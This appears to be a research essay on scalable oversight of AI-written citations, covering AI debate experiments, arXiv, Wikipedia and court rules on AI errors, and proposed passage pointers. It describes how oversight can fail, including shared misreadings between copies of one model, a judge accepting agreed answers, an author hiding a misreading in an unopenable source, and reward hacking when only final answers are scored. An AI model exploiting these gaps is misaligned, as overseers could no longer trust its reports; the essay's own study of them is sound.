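Some misreadings can't be refuted by quoting a short passage. Menick and colleagues give the example that less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". No sentence in Wikipedia states or contradicts this claim, so a debater would have to count the articles. A claim that a long review "mostly" found a benefit raises the same difficulty if the review never adds up its results. Each side can quote three studies that support it, and the judge learns little about the other fifty.

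An overseer can sometimes judge a claim from several quotes when one isn't enough. Michael and colleagues chose questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, and judges still did well. But their debaters only had to convey the plot of a short story. A methodological flaw that emerges from a table, an appendix and a footnote would be much harder to explain in a few hundred characters.

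Debate makes it easier to judge claims that something never happened. To prove from quotes that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to list every president's occupations. In a debate, the opponent needs only one counterexample, and the claim stands if the opponent can't find one. The same applies when a source doesn't address a point. The paper that counted focus groups doesn't include the sentence "we do not recommend this number", but an opponent can challenge the other side to quote a recommendation.

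This reasoning fails if both debaters misread the source in the same way. Most of these experiments use two copies of one model, which are likely to overlook the same footnote or misunderstand the same term. If both mistake a court's summary of a party's argument for the court's own opinion, neither will quote the line that shows whose argument it was. Assigning them opposite sides gives one a reason to look harder, but that debater may attack the citation on weaker grounds. Khan and colleagues also found that models often conceded when told to defend an answer they thought was wrong.

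Agreement between AI systems can make the problem worse. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses a method in which two AI consultants try to settle their differences before a judge decides. In its mathematical model, the judge almost always accepts an answer on which both consultants agree. A busy overseer may behave this way, but then a misreading shared by both consultants would almost always get through. Consultants built on different models might share fewer errors.

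Debate about one source also can't reveal what that source leaves out. A quote from the court decision that described the old "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions can't show that the Supreme Court later overruled it, and a quote from a study can't show that later attempts to replicate it failed. An opponent could expose these errors by quoting other documents, but the debate would then be about whether the claim is true, not only whether the citation supports it. It would also need more sources, and the judge would have to decide which to trust.

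Even when an opponent finds the right passage, the judge may not use it. Michael and colleagues found that when debates between people ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had used the evidence poorly in 46% of cases and the judge had missed a clear argument in 38%. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 errors by an AI judge on logic puzzles. The judge's faulty reasoning caused 11 of them, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw.

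### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

An overseer can also reject a bad citation for the wrong reason. An overseer might reject the claim about Amazon because the supporting quote is short, without noticing that the regulator had reached no view. The rejection would be right, but the overseer could not correct the sentence and might later reject a sound claim because its quote is short.

The debate experiments mostly measured whether verdicts were right. Michael's and Khan's teams studied the reasons behind wrong verdicts, but that doesn't show how many right verdicts were reached for poor reasons. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate and an AI judge to train models, acknowledges a similar gap. It scored only final answers, so a model could earn full marks with flawed reasoning.

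In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long answers to difficult questions, some of them flawed, with experts' notes on what was wrong. They asked AI models first to judge whether each answer was sound and then to name the error, and measured the two abilities separately. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognising flawed answers but worse at identifying what was wrong with them.

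The hardest set contained arguments about computer code that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of them, and human experts did so in 26%. The exact figures are uncertain because experts often disagreed about these cases and an AI model graded whether each explanation matched the experts' notes. The models tested are also more than a year old. But the pattern suggests that quote-based judging could miss such flaws, because a correct verdict makes people less likely to examine the argument behind it.

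Researchers could test this by asking judges to mark the quote that decided each verdict, then counting a verdict as fully correct only if that quote settled the question. This would add little work to existing experiments, since the judges already have the quotes.

### From one story to hundreds of sources

The experiments used stories as a stand-in for harder work. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, by one of the researchers who ran the New York University study, uses a long report on public policy or scientific experiments as an example of what overseers will need to judge. Stories are convenient because the researchers can know the answer in advance but the judge can't.

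In 91% of cases, judges in the New York debates began by putting the chance of each answer between 45% and 55%. Real overseers often start with beliefs about the subject, which can make judging harder. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and found that both groups judged factual claims more accurately after debate than after consultancy. The benefit was larger for people with mainstream views.

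Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, moved further from the story experiments by testing claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text for the debaters to quote. Many of the 507 human judges started from a false belief. Consultancy made no significant difference to their accuracy. Debate raised it from 41.3% to 57.6%, so judges still chose the wrong answer more than two times in five.

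Verified quotes may explain much of why accuracy was so much higher in the story experiments, although the judges' false beliefs could also explain the difference. AI judges gained less from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Newer research has also studied other questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, gives the judge the full problem and a proposed answer, and tests whether a critic helps the judge evaluate that answer. This is more like checking a proof than a citation, so the most direct evidence on hidden sources still comes from 2023 and 2024.

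Unlike a story question with two possible answers, one of them clearly right, a citation often comes with no rival answer. The source may also support the claim only partly. Two debaters could agree about every relevant passage and still disagree about whether "is associated with" justifies "contributes to". Khan and colleagues excluded questions that readers had found ambiguous, so their 88% figure does not cover such cases. It probably applies best to wrong dates, reversed findings and other errors that a single passage can settle.

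Debates also take a long time to judge when there are many sources. Khan and colleagues limited each debate to 900 words. Google's deep research agent cites 113 web addresses for an average question, so a debate of that length about each one would produce roughly 100,000 words in total. A judge reading 250 words a minute would need nearly seven hours to read them, while checking the pages directly at five minutes each would take more than nine hours. Debate would save little time on short web pages but a great deal on long or technical papers.

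It takes less work to hold one debate about the whole report and let the challenger choose which citation to attack. In the original debate proposal, the judge likewise had to settle only one part of an argument to decide the whole. Suppose a report contains five misreadings and the challenger has a 60% chance of recognising each, independently of the others. It then has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the judge decides correctly 84% of the time, the overseer will reject the report about 83% of the time after reading a single debate. Checking 20 of the report's 100 citations at random would turn up a misreading only 68% of the time, even if the checker recognised every misreading in the sample.

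The assumption of independence is optimistic, especially if the challenger is a copy of the model that wrote the report. The judge would also wrongly uphold 16% of the challenges to sound reports, and a successful challenge would correct only one of the five errors. The challenger must be able to read the sources. If it can open only half of them, an author who wanted to hide a misreading could put it in a claim that cites a source the challenger can't open.

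## Making the author show where the source supports the claim

Much of the work in checking whether a source supports a claim is finding the right passage, or establishing that there isn't one. An author who has read the source should know where the passage is, so an overseer could ask the author to point to it. Few institutions require this. arXiv punishes invented references, Wikipedia restricts AI-written text, and Florida's courts make filers vouch for their citations. Wiki Education does ask some Wikipedia editors to quote the paragraph behind each claim.

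### arXiv's ban for unchecked AI output

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that after the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will post them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) in July that arXiv imposes this condition only in some cases and typically drops it after three papers. A single offence is enough for a ban, but Slashdot reports that a moderator must document the problem and the section chair must confirm it. Authors can appeal.

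In the announcement quoted by 404 Media, Dietterich holds authors responsible for "incorrect references, or misleading content" from AI tools. That would include misreadings. But the ban applies only when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked the output, which a misreading seldom provides.

Under the ban, an invented reference also counts as a sign of wider carelessness. Dietterich told Nature that authors who fail to check "these simple things" have probably left other things unchecked. A moderator can therefore act on one invented reference without reading the sources behind the rest of the paper. The work involved is probably another reason not to read them. Sigurðsson said that the growing number of suspect submissions already puts a major strain on staff and volunteer moderators, and arXiv's mission is to share papers quickly, not to review them.

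Even this limited rule may be hard to enforce. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that thousands of manuscripts a year may contain invented references. arXiv would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If it pursued only a few, authors would have little reason to change their habits.

### Wikipedia and the quoted paragraph

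A 2025 rule on English Wikipedia lets administrators quickly delete AI-written pages that cite invented sources. According to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, the rule also covers links to completely unrelated material, such as a paper on a beetle species in an article about computer science. It therefore covers misread sources when the mismatch is obvious from the title, but not when a relevant source doesn't contain the claim.

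On 20 March 2026 Wikipedia editors adopted a broader guideline. Its central rule prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with some exceptions (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). The previous guideline covered only new articles (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may still accept a model's suggestions for their own writing if the model adds no content.

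The guideline regulates how people write, so it is neither an existence rule nor a support rule. Someone could follow it and still misread every source, or break it with a well-sourced paragraph. It is also hard to apply by style alone, because some people write like chatbots. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that editors should instead consider whether the text complies with Wikipedia's content policies. One of those policies requires readers to be able to find each claim in its source, so an editor may still have to read the sources.

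Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes a rule that makes the author show that the source supports each claim. When the detector Pangram flags a participant's text as AI-written, staff remove it if it is in a live article. They then ask the participant to confirm every claim by quoting the source paragraph it summarises. If the participant can, the text is allowed, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it. Otherwise, staff ask the participant not to publish it again. Most flagged text is still in drafts, so the request usually comes before readers see the article.

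Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content similarly requires an editor who wants to restore removed text to review it first, which may include checking that the sources support it. In both cases, the person who wants to keep the text bears the burden of showing that it is sound.

### What courts ask lawyers to show

In Florida, people who sign a court filing now certify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Florida Supreme Court added this line to the existing certification in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). The rule took effect on 15 June and applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves. Judges can punish a false certification with penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

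The word "exist" means that the cited authorities must be real, but the court did not define "accurately cited". The phrase could mean only that the case name, volume and page are correct, or it could also require the filing to describe the decision correctly. The broader reading fits the court's stated concern about AI output that "appears plausible but is in fact inaccurate", which covers more than invented authorities. Under either reading, the signer doesn't have to show a judge the supporting passage.

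Courts can punish misreadings without a certification rule. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had drafted briefs to the Sixth Circuit with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool. The briefs cited real authorities, but three of their quotations appeared in none of them. They also misrepresented two decisions, and the main brief cited one of these as reversing an increase in a defendant's sentence when the court had upheld it. The judges relied on lawyers' existing duties of competence and candour, and wrote that citing real authorities "does not absolve him". They removed Howe from the case, denied him payment and referred him for possible discipline.

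During the investigation, the judges ordered Howe to provide a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain any discrepancies. This resembles Wiki Education's request, but the judges had already found the errors themselves. They first became suspicious because one brief had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". Someone other than the author also did the first check in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), where the opposing party noticed that a government lawyer had invented quotations and misrepresented decisions.

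### Citations that point to a passage

Lawyers use a *pinpoint citation*, which gives the page as well as the case, to show where a source supports a claim. But page numbers differ between editions, and free court databases often omit the official ones.

A digital citation can point to the exact words in a source. Many web browsers support links that end with a phrase from the page, and the browser scrolls to that phrase and highlights it. If the phrase is no longer there, the page opens at the top, so an AI system should also save a copy of what it read. GopherCite, an early DeepMind system for answering questions, included verified quotes in its answers.

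A *passage pointer* useful to an overseer would identify the source and include a saved copy of it, the exact supporting words and their position in the text. Software could confirm that the words are there and show the surrounding paragraph beside the claim. This would be more informative than the short tags that academic search tools use. Tay notes that a model can tag one retrieved paper while taking its information from another. The tag passes the software's check because the tool retrieved both papers, but the software would not find a quote from the second paper in the first.

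If the paragraph the author points to doesn't support the claim, the overseer can send the claim back without having to show that nothing else in the source supports it.

### How much time a pointer saves

The earlier estimate of 25 hours for 100 citations assumed 15 minutes for each. Suppose that a pointer reduces this to two minutes, enough to read a paragraph of about 150 words, compare it with the claim and think about the difference. Some citations will still need a full check, because the paragraph is unclear or the overseer suspects that something is missing. If *r* is the time to read and judge a paragraph, *f* the share of citations that still need a full check and *s* the time for a full check, the average time per citation is

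*r* + *f* × *s*

With *r* at 2 minutes, *f* at 10% and *s* at 15 minutes, the average is 3.5 minutes per citation, so 100 citations take 5 hours 50 minutes. The 2-minute figure is a guess, so the table also shows the result at 3 minutes, the earlier low estimate for a support check.

| Share that still needs a full check | Time for 100 citations at 2 minutes per paragraph | Time at 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
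| 0% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 5 hours |
| 10% | 5 hours 50 minutes | 7 hours 30 minutes |
| 30% | 10 hours 50 minutes | 12 hours 30 minutes |
| 50% | 15 hours 50 minutes | 17 hours 30 minutes |

Pointers save the most time on long documents, where searching takes up most of the 15 minutes. They save little on a page like the UK regulator's, where the timetable is easy to find. Pointers also help when a source is behind a paywall, because the author can supply the paragraph. However, software without access to the source can't confirm that the paragraph is genuine.

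### Misreadings that a pointer misses

A paragraph exposes some kinds of misreading better than others:

| Kind of misreading | Whether the paragraph exposes it |
|---|---|
| Wrong detail | Usually, because the correct figure or date is next to the claim |
| Contradiction | Usually, unless the author points to a different paragraph |
| Addition | Yes, if the overseer checks every part of the sentence |
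| Overstatement | Only if the paragraph includes the source's limits |
| Selective quotation | Not if the qualification is elsewhere in the source |
| A view that the source only reports | Only if the paragraph shows whose view it is |

The 1980 letter on addiction is short enough to quote in full, so a pointer to the supporting passage would have shown later readers that it covered only hospital patients. But a pointer would not expose the error in citing the Missouri decision on unauthorised camping, because it would lead to the court's description of the law and not to the later part where the court struck the law down. A pointer could even make such errors harder to catch, because an overseer who finds a real supporting paragraph may stop reading.

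Pointers are still worthwhile if they help the overseer catch more misreadings than full checks would in the same time. In 5 hours 50 minutes, an overseer without pointers could fully check about 23 of the 100 citations. If five of the 100 were misreadings, a random sample of that size would catch 1.2 of them on average. Reading all 100 paragraphs would catch three if the paragraphs exposed 60% of misreadings. Pointers do better as long as they expose more than about 23%, assuming the overseer recognises every visible error. An overseer with ten hours could read every paragraph and fully check about 16 sources as well, which might catch some errors that the pointers miss.

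### The cost to honest authors

Careful authors would have to do this work as well as careless ones. An author who saves each passage while writing might spend a minute per citation, or under two hours for 100. One who has to find every passage again could spend 25 hours to save a single overseer about 19, so the total effort would fall only if at least two people check the work. An AI system that has just read the sources should have little extra work to do.

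This makes it reasonable to require pointers from AI research agents and from authors whose work many people will rely on. Requiring them for every student essay is harder to justify. Wiki Education limits the burden by asking only participants whose text Pangram flags. These can include people whose own writing looks like a chatbot's. But someone who read the sources can find the paragraphs much faster than someone who pasted in AI text, so the work falls mostly on people who skipped the reading.

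Some honest claims have no single supporting paragraph, such as a summary of thirty studies or a report that a long document never mentions something. An overseer who insisted on a single supporting paragraph would push authors towards narrow claims that stay close to their sources' wording.

### A signature is cheap

Signing a certification takes almost no effort. A columnist in the New York Daily Record found Florida's new wording close to absurd, since lawyers should obviously rely on real authorities. Howe already had a duty to verify his citations, and he failed to meet it despite spending six hours working on the AI's draft of his main brief. Another signature seems unlikely to have changed that.

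The certification may matter more for people without legal training. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counts 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database at the start of June 2026, about 60% of them involving people who represented themselves. These litigants don't have a lawyer's professional duties, and signing the statement shows them what the court expects.

Under Florida's rule, a judge who doubts a signed citation still has to open the decision and search it. If filers had to attach the passage behind each major legal claim, as Howe eventually had to supply his authorities, software could find false quotations by comparing them with the decision. Florida's court considered the local disclosure orders reasonable but replaced them for uniformity, and its opinion cites no evidence on whether they had reduced errors.

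### Passages chosen by an AI

A participant who receives Wiki Education's request could ask a chatbot to find the paragraphs. If the chatbot invents one, a text search will expose it. If it finds a paragraph that really supports the claim, the citation is sound even though the participant never read the source. A genuine paragraph that only seems to support the claim is harder to catch. Command R+ often cited a relevant document merely because it contained a phrase from the model's earlier answer, and a system asked to justify a finished sentence could choose passages the same way.

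An overseer can make this harder by asking for both the passage that best supports the claim and the passage that most limits it. A different AI system should look for the second, since the author's system has a reason to find nothing. For the Missouri decision, that search would probably turn up the ruling against the law. The overseer would then read two paragraphs per citation instead of one. At two minutes a paragraph, that adds 3 hours 20 minutes for 100 citations.

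### Penalties for errors that are easy to prove

A penalty for invented references gives authors a reason to run a lookup tool, but not to read their sources. Suppose 100 careless authors each submit a paper, and 50 of the papers contain an invented reference. Moderators who found every invented reference could ban 50 authors. If 40 of those authors first ran a lookup tool and replaced the bad references, only 10 would face a ban, but any misreadings in the 100 papers would remain. Invented references would also become a less useful sign of wider carelessness, because authors could clean up their reference lists without reading their sources.

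Courts can penalize a misreading when the source flatly contradicts the claim. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes a brief that cited *United States v. Alvarez* to argue that the First Amendment does not protect knowingly false statements of fact. The court found that *Alvarez* states the opposite. In a February opinion, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) of the Fifth Circuit describes an order that required a lawyer to explain "assertions that were not supported by the underlying case law". Overstatements remain hard to punish, but requiring the author to supply the supporting passage avoids some of this difficulty, because an overseer can reject an unconvincing passage without proving misconduct.

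### Evidence of effect

Wiki Education has the most relevant data. The share of its students' new content that Pangram flagged peaked in the spring term of 2025. The organisation began its interventions that autumn, and the share has since fallen to just above 10%. Of the surveyed instructors who had received alerts about their students' work, 87% found them somewhat or very useful.

The falling share measures how much text looks AI-written, not how often students misread sources. It probably means fewer misreadings, because the organisation's earlier review found them in more than two-thirds of flagged articles. But some students may have learned to disguise AI text, and Wiki Education acknowledges it has no good way to tell how much Pangram misses. The quoting rule was also one of several changes. Students received training and repeated warnings against pasting in chatbot text, and Wikipedia's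 own ban followed in March 2026.

Wiki Education could measure the effect on misreadings by checking the sources in a random sample of articles from each term, including articles that Pangram did not flag. To separate the effect of the quoting rule from that of the warnings, it could ask a randomly chosen half of the flagged participants to quote their paragraphs and send the rest only the usual guidance. It could then compare how many misreadings remained in the text each group published afterwards.
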